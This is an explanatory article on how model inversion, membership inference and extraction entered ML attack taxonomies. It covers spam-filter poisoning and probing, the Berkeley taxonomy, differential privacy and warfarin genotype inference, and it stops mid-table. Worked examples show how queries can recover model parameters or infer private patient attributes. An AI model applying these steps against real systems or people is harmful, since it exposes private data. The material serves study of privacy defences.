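# How model inversion, membership inference and model extraction entered taxonomies of attacks on machine learning

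## Background: models, queries and the first taxonomy of attacks

A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies them by properties such as the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. In 2006, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an influential early taxonomy, which covered attacks that make a model give wrong answers. Later taxonomies also include attacks that obtain information from a model. Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer something about its inputs, such as a hidden attribute of one person. Membership inference infers whether a given record was in the model's training data. Model extraction builds a copy of the model from its answers to queries.

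### What a trained model contains

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In a hospital's spam filter, for example, the inputs are emails and the classes are "spam" and "legitimate". A learning algorithm derives the filter's rules from a training set of past emails, each with the correct label, and stores them as numbers called the model's parameters. A regression model is trained in the same way but returns a quantity, such as the number of minutes before someone replies to an email.

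SpamBayes, a free spam filter that the Berkeley group used for its experiments, is simple enough to follow by hand. As Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, explain, the filter gives every word w a raw score:

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain w. A word that occurs only in spam scores 1, and a word that occurs only in legitimate mail scores 0. One or two sightings are weak evidence, so the filter pulls the raw score towards a neutral starting value x:

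f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) / (s + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, and s sets the weight of the starting value x. Suppose the hospital trains its filter on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and "biopsy" occurs in five legitimate ones and no spam. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the word's score is 0.08. The filter's parameters are its table of word scores.

For a new email, SpamBayes combines the scores of the most informative words into one message score between 0 and 1. Such a score is called a confidence score, an estimate of how likely a label is to be right. SpamBayes uses two thresholds to turn it into a decision. By default, it labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a single threshold and two emails with scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold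 of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, and a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. A higher threshold means fewer false positives (legitimate mail marked as spam) but more false negatives (spam that gets through).

A model overfits when it performs better on its training data than on new data from the same source. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes the extreme case, in which the model is a lookup table. A hospital filter that stored its 2,000 training messages with their labels would make no mistakes on those messages but would have no basis for classifying a new one. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) reports a milder case in an email virus detector that kept a separate model for each user. After only a few messages from a new user, the detector marked nearly all normal mail as viruses, but it improved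 as more mail arrived. The usual remedy is regularisation, in which the learning algorithm minimises the total error on the training set plus a penalty, λJ(f), that grows with the complexity of the model f. Overfitting also matters for privacy, because an overfitted model tends to respond differently to the records it was trained on, and an outsider may be able to detect the difference.

### Security goals, threat models and query access

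Security engineers usually work with three goals. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and outputs are correct, and availability means that authorized people can use the system. A threat model describes what the defender expects an attacker to want, know and be able to do. These headings are still in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), arranges its taxonomy by attackers' goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, as does the November draft by Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

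An attacker's knowledge of a model can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, which for the hospital filter means the table of word scores. A black-box attacker has only query access, which means sending chosen messages and seeing the label or score that comes back.

Query access can reveal a model's parameters and information about its training data. Leaving email headers aside, the SpamBayes formulas give a one-word message the same score as the word itself. An outsider who submits "biopsy" alone and sees the score therefore learns one of the filter's parameters, 0.08, and can copy the whole table of word scores with enough such queries. The outsider can also submit a patient's surname. A score of 0.5 suggests that the name never occurred in training, and a lower score suggests that staff have written it in legitimate mail. Hiding the scores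 only partly prevents this, because the filter's labels can still reveal whether a name is known. In this example, a name that occurs in at least three legitimate messages and in no spam has a score of 0.125 or less and is labelled "legitimate", while an unknown name is labelled "unsure". Most models' parameters are harder to recover, but the example contains the basic elements of both extraction and inversion.

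A spammer in the 2000s had to get such answers indirectly, for instance from bounced messages or from images that loaded when a recipient opened the mail. Machine learning as a service made query access an ordinary product. A customer uploads labelled data to a hosted platform, which trains a model and puts it behind an online interface. The customer, or anyone the customer admits, can then send inputs and receive predictions, often for a fee per query. The parameters and the training data stay on the platform's servers. Any paying user could then be a black-box attacker, trying to learn facts about the people in the uploaded data or to copy the model, which may earn its owner money with every query.

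### Differential privacy

A formal standard for leaks of this kind appeared in 2006, the same year as the Berkeley taxonomy. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, give the definition in its updated form. Two datasets are neighbours if one of them contains a single extra record and they are otherwise the same. A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

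Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

The parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. The maximum factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. For the hospital, M would be the training procedure and its output would be the finished filter.

Dwork and colleagues release a single number privately by adding random noise to it. The noise's typical size is the number's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the true answer, divided by ε. Adding or removing one message changes the count of messages that mention "biopsy" by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1. At ε = 0.1 the noise is typically around ten messages, enough to hide a true count of five.

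By design, differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds to what others can learn. Suppose a study finds that smoking goes with lung disease, and someone who knows that Alice smokes concludes that she is at high risk. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because the conclusion would follow whether or not Alice's record was in the data. Whether an inference about Alice from a general pattern should count as a privacy violation is a separate question, which later became central to work on attacks on models.

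### The Berkeley taxonomy of 2006 and 2010

Barreno and colleagues set out their scheme in 2006 with a network intrusion detector as the running example. The fuller version by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, uses spam filters. Both classify an attack along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished model.
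- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful input past the detector as a false negative. An availability attack makes the system unusable, in the 2010 version mostly through false positives.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a few. An indiscriminate attack will settle for any of a broad class.

Two options on each of three axes give eight classes. The 2010 paper fills all eight with hypothetical attacks on a spam filter:

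| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mis-train the filter to pass one planned spam | Mis-train the filter to block one particular message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mis-train the filter to pass any of several spams | Mis-train the filter to block normal mail in general |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Forge a sender's address so that replies flood that person's inbox |
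| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whichever spam will get through | Flood any of several inboxes in the same way |

The Berkeley group also carried out some of these attacks. In the dictionary attack of Nelson and colleagues, the attacker sends emails that each contain a whole dictionary. The recipients correctly label them as spam, and the filter trains on them and comes to treat every word in the dictionary as more likely to indicate spam. In the hospital example, adding 20 such emails to the 2,000 training messages raises the score of "biopsy" from 0.08 to 0.79. In the actual experiments, Barreno reports, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages and used a list of common words from Usenet discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the emails are so long. At 2% of the messages,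 the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words and symbols as the entire original training set.

The attack is causative because it works through training, an availability attack because it causes false positives, and indiscriminate because the attacker does not care which legitimate messages are misclassified. It becomes targeted if the attacker fills the emails only with words likely to occur in one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The targeted version changed how the filter classified 60% of target messages when the attacker could guess just 30% of their words.

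### Why the scheme had no place for a leak

The outsider who queries the hospital filter with surnames is carrying out an exploratory attack, which can be targeted at one patient. The attack fits neither option on the axis of security violation, because it lets no spam through and blocks no legitimate mail.

The omission follows from the kind of system that the taxonomy describes. Barreno and colleagues limit their 2010 analysis to detectors that separate harmful from benign input. Such a detector protects assets, and the attacker benefits when it misclassifies an input. They model this as a game between attacker and defender, in which each round ends by summing a cost C(x, f(x), y) over the inputs, where x is the input, f(x) the classifier's label and y the true label. An attacker who learns a patient's diagnosis while every label stays correct does not change that sum. The surname query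 also falls outside the paper's definition of integrity attacks, which covers only those that compromise assets through false negatives. This is so even if patient data count as assets under the paper's broader integrity goal of keeping attackers away from system assets.

The scheme treated existing attempts to copy a model as preparation for evasion. In 2005 the computer scientists Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied how attackers could use queries to reverse engineer a classifier. Their attackers look for an input that the classifier will accept and that is as close as possible to the one they would ideally send. Lowd and Meek showed that a manageable number of queries is enough to find it for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. The 2010 survey files this work under exploratory integrity attacks. The 2006 paper mentions an example closer to later extraction attacks.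 In 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming trained a second spam filter, in effect a substitute model, on feedback from the one under attack, then used it to find words that would get spam past the first. In both cases the full or partial copy was a tool for getting a wrong decision, and nobody counted the copying as a loss in itself.

The Berkeley texts discuss secrecy mostly as a defence: attackers will find it harder to evade a filter if they cannot learn its training data or the features it uses. Barreno and colleagues doubted in 2006 how much this would gain, since an attacker usually knows something about the problem already, and they assumed as standard practice that the learning algorithm itself is public. But they also mentioned disclosure of information as a possible result of an attack. They wrote that an attack may try to make a learner "report information about its internal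 state", and that knowledge of the decision boundary, the line between what the detector accepts and rejects, might let an adversary infer confidential information about the training set. Their 2006 definition of an exploratory attack also included probing the learner to discover information, whereas the 2010 definition refers to exploiting misclassifications.

The hospital filter example comes from Berkeley. Barreno suggested in a 2008 thesis that a filter trained on the email of medical staff might hold sensitive medical information in its internal state, and that an attacker might want that information for its own sake. The 2010 paper repeats the point among the research directions in its closing discussion. It calls for a theory that could measure the value of leaked information, since a leaked social security number does far more harm than a leaked postal code, and suggests classical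 information theory and its later computational variants as foundations. It cites nothing on differential privacy, which was then four years old. Differential privacy would have answered only part of the question, because ε bounds how much an output can depend on one record but does not measure how much harm the disclosure would do.

None of these remarks came with an experiment or changed the grid. In 2011, Huang, Joseph and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* added privacy to the grid as a third kind of security violation.

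## A privacy category without attacks: the Berkeley taxonomy of 2011

Two of the 2011 paper's five authors were still at Berkeley, and the paper grew out of a talk that one of them, J. D. Tygar, gave at a security workshop in 2010. The privacy category was a late addition. Eleven months before publication, another of the five, Nelson, still listed only two security goals, integrity and availability, in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). Huang and colleagues kept the three axes of the 2006 scheme and acknowledged that it had not captured privacy violations. The new category expanded the grid from eight classes to twelve.

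### What counted as a privacy violation

Huang and colleagues define the new violation in two ways, and the difference matters for later attacks. In their list of categories, the adversary "obtains information from the learner, compromising the secrecy or privacy of the system's users". In the explanation that follows, the attacker uses the filter's responses to infer confidential information that went into the learning process. An outsider who learns a patient's name from a hospital's spam filter meets both definitions. If the outsider learns instead that the hospital bought most of its training messages from another company, only the second definition applies, because no user's privacy suffers.

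Huang and colleagues treat privacy in a separate section because they consider it "qualitatively different" from the other two violations. They do not explain the difference, but they model attacks as a game scored by the classifier's mistakes, and a privacy attacker may not want to cause any. They therefore needed another measure of success, which they took from differential privacy.

### The brute-force attack

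The attacker in their main example already knows nearly everything. A database holds n records, and the attacker knows all of them except the last. An algorithm M publishes something computed from the whole database, such as an average or a trained classifier. The attacker knows how M works, apart from any random numbers it draws, and has unlimited computing power. The attack has three steps:

1. For each value that the missing record could have, add it to the known records and simulate M, to learn which results would appear and how often.
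2. Query the real M a number of times, to estimate how often it gives each result.
3. Pick the candidate value whose simulated results are closest to the real ones.

Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of five patients, which is 50, and an attacker knows that four of them are 30, 40, 50 and 60. If the fifth patient were 60, the average would be 48; if 80, it would be 52. Only an age of 70 gives 50. One query is enough because the average contains no randomness.

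The hospital could add noise to the average. Huang and colleagues call two databases neighbours if they differ in the value of one record. If ages run from 0 to 100, changing one age can move the average of five by at most 20, so the sensitivity is 20. At ε = 0.1, the typical size of the noise is 20 / 0.1 = 200 years. The true average would be 42 if the fifth patient were 30 and 50 if the patient were 70, and the noise hides this 8-year gap. A single noisy answer can be at most e^(8/200), or about 1.04, times as likely under one candidate age as under the other. An attacker who began with even odds would end up at most 51% sure.

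The published average is useless too, but only because the database is so small. With 1,000 patients, the sensitivity falls to 0.1 and the typical noise to one year, so the average is still informative. Whether the last patient is 30 or 70 now changes the true average by only 0.04 years, and the attacker is again at most 51% sure.

An attacker who can ask for the average repeatedly, with fresh noise each time, can cancel out the noise. In this example, about 5,000 answers would be enough to tell 30 from 70 correctly five times in six. Huang and colleagues assume that the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of records. That condition alone does not prevent this attack, because the number of answers needed depends on ε and would be the same for five patients or a million. The owner has to choose an ε small enough for the number of answers M will give.

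If M is a training algorithm, "querying" it here means training a new classifier, with new noise each time. The attacks of the following years instead send many inputs to one finished model. If the training algorithm added its noise once, before release, the attacker can't average it away by sending more inputs.

The guarantee also holds against a causative version of the attack, in which the attacker chooses the n − 1 records instead of only knowing them.

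### Theory, and one attack that the paper did not cite

The privacy section of the 2011 paper is based on research about databases. Huang and colleagues cite no attack on a deployed machine learning model. The closest thing to a successful attack in the section is a theorem that Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim published in 2003. They considered a database of n bits that returns a noisy sum of any chosen subset. If the noise grows more slowly than the square root of n, an attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole database.

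The 2011 taxonomy could have included a real example of its new privacy class from the start, because one had been published that May. *You Might Also Like*, by Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, studied recommender systems, which use customers' behaviour to learn what products go together. Using public data from Amazon, Last.fm, LibraryThing and Hunch, the paper showed that changes in the recommendations over time could reveal individual users' purchases and other transactions. An outsider who infers a purchase from a public list is carrying out an exploratory privacy attack as the taxonomy defines it.

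The privacy category stayed empty for longer for other kinds of model. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) adopted the category and invented examples for it. In one, the attacker adds malicious PDFs with the marks of a particular author to the training data of a malicious-PDF detector, then tests whether the detector blocks other files with those marks. The results may reveal something about who wrote the other files in the training set.

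In the abstract of this chapter, Biggio and colleagues say they will demonstrate that privacy attacks on support vector machines are feasible. (A support vector machine is a classifier that, in its basic form, separates two classes with the widest possible margin.) But the section on privacy only sketches a version of the brute-force attack, in which the attacker guesses the missing record, retrains the model, and adjusts the guess until the retrained model resembles the released one. They did not try this attack, and they state that nobody had yet explored practical privacy attacks on these models.

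They did have a defence, from earlier work by some of the same researchers. It adds random noise to each of the F weights of the trained model, with a typical size of

4Cκ√F / ε

where C controls how closely the model fits its training data and κ is the maximum length of an input, taken as a vector. The cost can be high. Take a spam filter with 2,000 training messages, 10,000 words as features, κ = 1, C = 1/2,000 and ε = 1. The noise on each weight is typically 0.2, while the weights themselves cannot average more than 0.01 in size. A filter like this would need far more training messages before the noise became tolerable. In 2014 a designer could therefore calculate the price of protection quite precisely, with no experiment to indicate how large the danger was.

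### Copying a classifier in order to evade it

The 2011 paper discusses an attack that learns a model's parameters through queries, but under a different heading. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied linear classifiers that block an input if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The attacker starts with one blocked input and one accepted input, and can submit others, but sees only whether the classifier blocks or accepts each one.

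Suppose an intrusion detector takes two measurements of a network connection, a and b, and blocks the connection if 2a + 4b > 10. The attacker knows that it blocks (6, 0) and accepts (0, 0), so the weight of a must be positive. The attacker keeps b at 0 and repeatedly halves the interval between a = 0 and a = 6, finding that the decision changes at a = 5. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decision, so the attacker can set the weight of a to 1. The attacker then sets a to 4, one unit below the boundary, and raises b until the detector blocks the connection, which happens just above b = 0.5. Half a unit of b therefore adds as much to the sum as one unit of a, so the weight of b is 2. This gives the rule a + 2b > 5, which agrees with the original on every input.

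Lowd and Meek proved that, for any number of continuous features, this method finds each weight as precisely as the attacker likes, with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. This would later be called model extraction, but for Lowd and Meek it was the first half of an evasion attack. In the second half, the attacker uses the weights to find the feature whose change has the most effect relative to how undesirable the change is to the attacker, and changes that feature until the classifier accepts the input. They write that the adversary's goal is "not to perfectly model the classifier".

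Their results for spam filters show that learning how a filter works can be much harder than evading it. When the features are the presence or absence of words, even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known. But the attacker can find a message that gets through by changing at most twice the minimum number of words.

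Lowd and Meek tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with an attacker who could add or remove the 1,000 most common English words. The median attack took about 25,000 queries against one filter and 10,000 against the other, and changed about 11% more words than the best possible disguise. These figures exclude failed runs. Across all the word lists tested, 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second failed because the attacker never found a feature that changed the decision.

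Huang and colleagues left this work under exploratory integrity attacks, which is reasonable given its purpose. The group's follow-up work moved further from copying by showing that an attacker can evade a wider family of classifiers without recovering their parameters or full decision boundary.

To count as a confidentiality attack, Lowd and Meek's work would have needed to measure success by how often the copy agrees with the original, and to identify a victim who loses something when the copy exists. They came close to identifying such a victim in their conclusion, where they ask when adversaries could reverse engineer regression functions "such as car insurance rates". A rival insurer might want such a formula without wishing to evade anything. The 2011 definition would still have been too narrow to cover this case, because it protects users and training data, and the formula belongs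 to the insurer. In their abstract, Biggio and colleagues define privacy breaches more broadly, to include learning a model's internal parameters, but they analyze only the privacy of training records.

### Learning about a whole training set

Training data can be a trade secret even if it contains nothing private. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013), in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, imagine a speech recogniser that beats its competitors because its maker chose better recordings. A competitor who obtains the software would want to know what kind of speakers the maker used. Researchers now call it property inference when an attacker learns a statistical fact about the training set as a whole.

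The attacker first picks a property, for example that all the speakers have an Indian accent, and assembles many training sets, some with the property and some without. The attacker trains a classifier on each set, using the same algorithm as the target, and labels the classifier's parameters by whether its training set had the property. The attacker then trains another model, the meta-classifier, on these labelled parameters, and feeds it the target's parameters to predict whether the target's training set had the property.

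Ateniese and colleagues tried this with 11,137 English recordings from VoxForge, an open-source speech project. Their recognisers stored a separate statistical model for each phoneme, or unit of sound, and the researchers took 25 averages and 25 variances from each model. They trained a decision tree on 5,420 of these phoneme descriptions, half of them from recognisers trained on Indian speakers. The tree classified 91% of 1,016 test descriptions correctly. When they kept only the five phonemes that differed most between the accents, it classified 306 out of 314 correctly, or 97%. These scores are for individual phonemes, so they do not measure how often an attacker would judge a whole recogniser correctly.

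The experiment also made things easy for the attacker, who had the complete classifier and knew its algorithm. Ateniese and colleagues defend this by arguing that vendors often ship their classifiers inside software that a competitor can take apart. A bigger limitation is that the training sets were strongly biased. The researchers concede that classifiers trained on such sets would probably perform poorly and be unlikely to appear in a commercial product. They did not test any commercial product, because they could not get legal permission. The experiment did not establish whether the method could tell a training set with 40% Indian speakers from one with 20%.

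They also argued that differential privacy does not help. In a second experiment, they used a differentially private algorithm to cluster each of 70 sets of network traffic, some with visits to Google and some without. The cluster centres in their plots still differ visibly between the two kinds of set, though the paper reports no error rate. This result is unsurprising, because ε limits the effect of a single record. If two datasets differ in 1,000 records, the limit rises from e^ε to e^(1000ε), which is far too large to give any useful protection even at ε = 0.1.

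This attack fits the second of the two 2011 definitions, since it infers confidential information that went into the learning process. It does not fit the first, because it harms the vendor, and Ateniese and colleagues say they are "not interested in privacy leaks". Differential privacy, the only measure of success that Huang and colleagues offered for the category, would not capture it either. To include the attack, a taxonomy would have had to cover the secrets of a model's owner as well as those of the people in the data. To show a practical threat to the owner's secrets, the researchers would also have needed to take a model good enough to sell and recover from it a property that its vendor wanted to hide.

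## Inferring a patient's genes from a drug-dosing model, 2014

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) showed that someone who has a formula for dosing a blood thinner, and knows what dose a patient takes, can often infer which variants of a gene the patient carries. The attack targeted a patient's secret, whereas Ateniese and colleagues targeted a vendor's. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues named it model inversion because the attacker uses the formula's output to infer one of its inputs. Researchers now often call this form attribute inference, since "model inversion" also covers a later attack that reconstructs faces.

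Under the 2011 taxonomy, this attack is an exploratory privacy violation. The attacker knows part of one patient's record and some published statistics. That is far less than in the 2011 paper's brute-force attack, where the attacker knows every record in the database except one.

### Private data, published models

Warfarin prevents strokes by making blood less likely to clot. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over weeks of clinic visits.

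Part of the difference is genetic. The gene VKORC1 affects how the body recycles vitamin K, which blood needs in order to clot. It has a common variant, G, and a less common one, A. Everyone has two copies of the gene, so a patient's genotype is G/G, A/G or A/A. The gene CYP2C9, which affects how the body breaks down drugs, has six possible genotypes. According to earlier research that Fredrikson and colleagues cite, the two genes, age and height together explain 54% of the variation in the dose patients need.

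By early 2013, more than 50 papers had proposed ways to predict the dose from such information. Researchers often kept the patient data to themselves but published the fitted models in their papers. Fredrikson and colleagues asked whether the models alone revealed anything about the patients. They used data that the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries. They treated this public dataset, which contains no names, as a stand-in for similar datasets that hospitals keep private. The consortium's model is a linear regression, which predicts the dose as a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics.

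The attacker has five things:

- the dosing model;
- the patient's stable dose, meaning the dose that eventually kept their clotting in the target range;
- some of the patient's other attributes, which are either age group, race, height and weight, or everything in the record except the two genotypes;
- the marginal distribution of each attribute, such as the share of patients with each genotype;
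- statistics on how far the model's predictions tend to be from the true dose.

Medical papers commonly include the last two. The stable dose is harder to get, though anyone who sees the patient's prescriptions may know it. An attacker who reads the model in a journal can see all its weights, but the attack only requires feeding in inputs and reading the predictions, so query access to a hosted copy would be enough.

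### How the attack works

The attacker fills in each possible genotype in turn and runs the model on the completed record. Each genotype's weight is its frequency among patients multiplied by how well the predicted dose fits the patient's known dose. The attacker guesses the genotype with the largest weight.

As an invented example, suppose a patient's stable dose is 20 mg a week and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg. The attacker knows all the patient's other attributes. In the table, a fit of 1 means the prediction equals the real dose.

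| Genotype | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 30% | 45 mg | 0.04 | 0.013 | 3% |
| A/G | 40% | 35 mg | 0.32 | 0.130 | 32% |
| A/A | 30% | 25 mg | 0.88 | 0.265 | 65% |

Using the model, the attacker guesses A/A and estimates a 65% chance of being right, whereas the best guess without the model would be A/G, with a 40% chance.

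If the attacker does not know another attribute, the algorithm also tries every value of that attribute and adds up the results. Suppose one patient in ten takes a second medicine that lowers the predicted dose by 10 mg, and the attacker does not know whether this patient takes it. The low dose now has another possible explanation, and the probability of A/A falls to 60%.

These weights follow from Bayes' rule. The probability of genotype t, given what the attacker knows, is proportional to the total probability of all complete records that contain t, match the known attributes and go with the known dose y. For one such record x′, that probability is p(x′) times the chance that a patient with this record needs dose y. The attacker knows neither factor exactly. For p(x′), Fredrikson and colleagues use the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes nothing beyond the published frequencies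 and so treats all d attributes as independent. For the other factor they use π(y, f(x′)), the probability that the true dose is y when the model f predicts f(x′). This gives

weight(t) = Σ π(y, f(x′)) · p₁(x′₁) · p₂(x′₂) · … · p_d(x′_d)

where the sum runs over all records x′ that contain t and match the known attributes.

If the assumptions hold, no other method makes fewer mistakes on average with the same information. But the attributes are not independent. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, call independence a very strong assumption and recommend starting from the probability of each value given the person's other attributes. For example, VKORC1 variants are much more common in some ancestries than in others, so an attacker who knows a patient's race could start with a better guess than one based on overall frequencies.

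Some models also contain too little information to invert. If a formula only checks whether a patient is over 60, its output cannot reveal the patient's exact age.

### What the attack recovered

Fredrikson and colleagues fitted the dosing model to 2,644 patients and set aside another 853 for validation. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype would be right for 36% of patients. The attack was right for up to 58% of the training patients. A classifier trained specifically to predict the genotype did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack.

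Neither the attack nor the purpose-built classifier predicted patients' CYP2C9 genotype more accurately than always guessing the most common one, which about 75% of patients have.

The attack also worked on the validation patients, whose records were not used in training. It was more accurate on training patients, by about 3 points for VKORC1 and about 1.5 points for CYP2C9. Roughly 19 of the 22 points for VKORC1 therefore came from a general relationship between genes and doses, which an attacker could have exploited through the model for any warfarin patient.

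The 3-point difference suggests that the model also leaked something about its own training patients. Its standard error is about 2 points, so chance could easily produce a difference this large on one split of the data. Better evidence comes from 100 rounds of cross-validation, in which the attack did better on average on the training patients (p < 0.01). The researchers do not report the average gap.

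### Differential privacy and simulated patients

Fredrikson and colleagues then tested whether differential privacy would stop the attack. Their main method was the functional mechanism, which adds noise to the error function that the regression minimises. They trained 100 private models at each of five values of ε between 0.25 and 100.

At ε = 1 or less, the attack did no better on training patients than on validation patients. It also lost most of its overall accuracy, and at ε = 1 it guessed VKORC1 only 5 points better than the baseline. At ε = 5 the attack again did better on training patients, and by ε = 20 the private models were nearly as easy to invert as the ordinary one.

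A second method released an artificial dataset built from noisy counts of patients. At every ε, it leaked more about VKORC1 than the private regression did, although its formal guarantee was the same. So a hospital cannot judge from ε alone how well an attacker could guess a genotype.

The noise also makes the model worse at predicting doses. The researchers simulated a clinical trial to measure how this would affect patients. They simulated each patient with three starting doses of warfarin: the standard 10 mg a day, a dose from the ordinary genetic model, and a dose from a private model. The simulation then followed standard rules to adjust each dose according to the patient's clotting until day 90. The researchers used a physiological model to predict the clotting and published figures to convert it into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

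With private models at ε = 5 or less, these risks rose to as much as 1.26 times those of the standard dose. Some risks fell below the standard level at ε = 20 or more, but at those values the models gave little protection against inversion. The researchers concluded that no value of ε made these methods both safe for patients and effective at hiding their genes. The comparison was demanding for the private models, because a fixed starting dose reveals nothing about anyone's genes.

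### A better private model is easier to invert

The risk to patients turned out to depend on how the noise was added. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, used the same data but added the noise to the weights after training, as in the defence Biggio and colleagues described for support vector machines. They trained the model with a regularisation penalty, which limits how far one patient's record can move the weights and so reduces the noise required. Even at ε = 0.1, their models predicted doses almost as well as a model without noise, and in simulation they put patients at much lower risk than the functional mechanism did.

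They were also easier to invert. At ε = 0.2, the attack predicted VKORC1 correctly for 45% of patients, compared with 35% for the functional mechanism. The 45% comes from an idealised version that chose its settings using the training data, which a truly private method cannot do freely, but a version with settings fixed in advance gave very similar results.

The attack's 35% accuracy against the functional mechanism is no better than always guessing the most common genotype. The functional mechanism predicted doses much less accurately than the new method, with a mean squared error of 22.57 against 1.82. At this level of ε, the attack failed on the older models largely because they had learned so little about warfarin. More data, like the better method, improved both the dose predictions and the attack. When Wu and colleagues increased the share of the training data they used from 10% to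 90% at ε = 0.5, the attack's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%.

All these figures are for validation patients, who had no records in the training data for differential privacy to protect. Wu and colleagues similarly explain that differential privacy is a property of the training process, while inversion exploits the trained model. As private training methods improve, their models get closer to the best possible dosing formula. If that formula links a gene to a dose closely enough to be inverted, a good private model can be inverted too.

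### Is a statistical inference a privacy breach?

Some of the people who developed differential privacy think most of this is not a breach. Frank McSherry, a co-author of the 2006 paper that defined it, wrote a 2016 blog post titled "Statistical inference considered harmful". OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a course reading list, describes the post as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. Jayaraman and Evans cite the post for the view that learning statistical facts about a population is simply science.

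Ten researchers, including the 2006 paper's other three authors, set out the same position in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021). They were responding to other researchers, who had found that differentially private US census data predicted voters' race from their names and addresses about as well as older data did, and who took this as a sign of weak protection.

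Bun and colleagues reply with an example like that of Alice, the smoker whose risk of lung disease anyone can infer, but about a 40-year-old man who smokes. Scientists established that smoking causes cancer before he was born, so their work cannot have violated his privacy. To think otherwise, Bun and colleagues write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack". They add that the prediction depends on the input and not on the man, since changing the input to "non-smoker" changes the prediction.

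The argument applies strongly to warfarin. People with certain VKORC1 variants need different doses, a fact of human biology that medical journals had reported before 2014. The inference would work just as well on a patient who had refused to take part in the research. The stable dose, which the attacker got from another source, is what exposes the patient. If learning the relationship counts as a breach, then every study that learns anything about dosing violates privacy.

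There is also a mathematical reason not to demand a stronger privacy guarantee. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone could not learn without it. As Fredrikson and colleagues recount, Cynthia Dwork later proved that no useful release of data can meet this standard. Differential privacy replaced it with an achievable standard that does not compare an attacker's beliefs before and after the release.

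The objection does not apply to the 3-point gap between training and validation patients. If that gap is real, the model revealed extra information about the training patients because they took part, which is the kind of harm that differential privacy is meant to limit. In the 2014 experiments, private regression at ε = 1 or less removed any detectable gap.

Whether the remaining 19 points count as a privacy violation depends on what "privacy" should mean. Han and Wang point out in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that differential privacy assumes that learning about one person from other people's records is not a violation, but they argue that such inferences can disclose private information if they are accurate enough. A patient whose insurer has worked out their genotype may not care whose records were used to build the insurer's formula.

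Another response was to define the attack more precisely. In 2016, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks*, proposed describing it as a game, as cryptographers do with attacks on ciphers. In a typical game, a referee draws a record, gives the attacker the model and part of the record, and checks the attacker's guess. The rules must specify where the record comes from and what to compare the attacker's success with. One option is the success of someone without the model, which measures everything the model reveals. Another is to compare the attacker's success on training records with that on other records, as Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) did in their work on overfitting. This measures only the added risk from being in the training data, and of the two measures, differential privacy limits only this one. The 2016 paper left a fully rigorous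 definition to future work.

### Attribute inference and imputation

Statisticians have long filled in missing survey answers from the answers people did give, a practice called imputation that is not traditionally considered an attack. Jayaraman and Evans asked whether attribute inference achieves anything more than imputation. If someone with a sample of similar records could guess a hidden attribute just as well without the model, releasing the model adds no risk.

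They trained neural networks on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had undergone. The attacker had to find Hispanic patients among 10,000 patients from the training records, about 28% of whom were Hispanic. The attacker had a separate sample of complete records from the same population. The table gives each attacker's share of correct guesses for the 100 patients it was most confident about.

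| Attacker's access to the model | 5,000 sample records | 500 sample records | 50 sample records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imputation) | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Query access | 60% | 42% | 33% |
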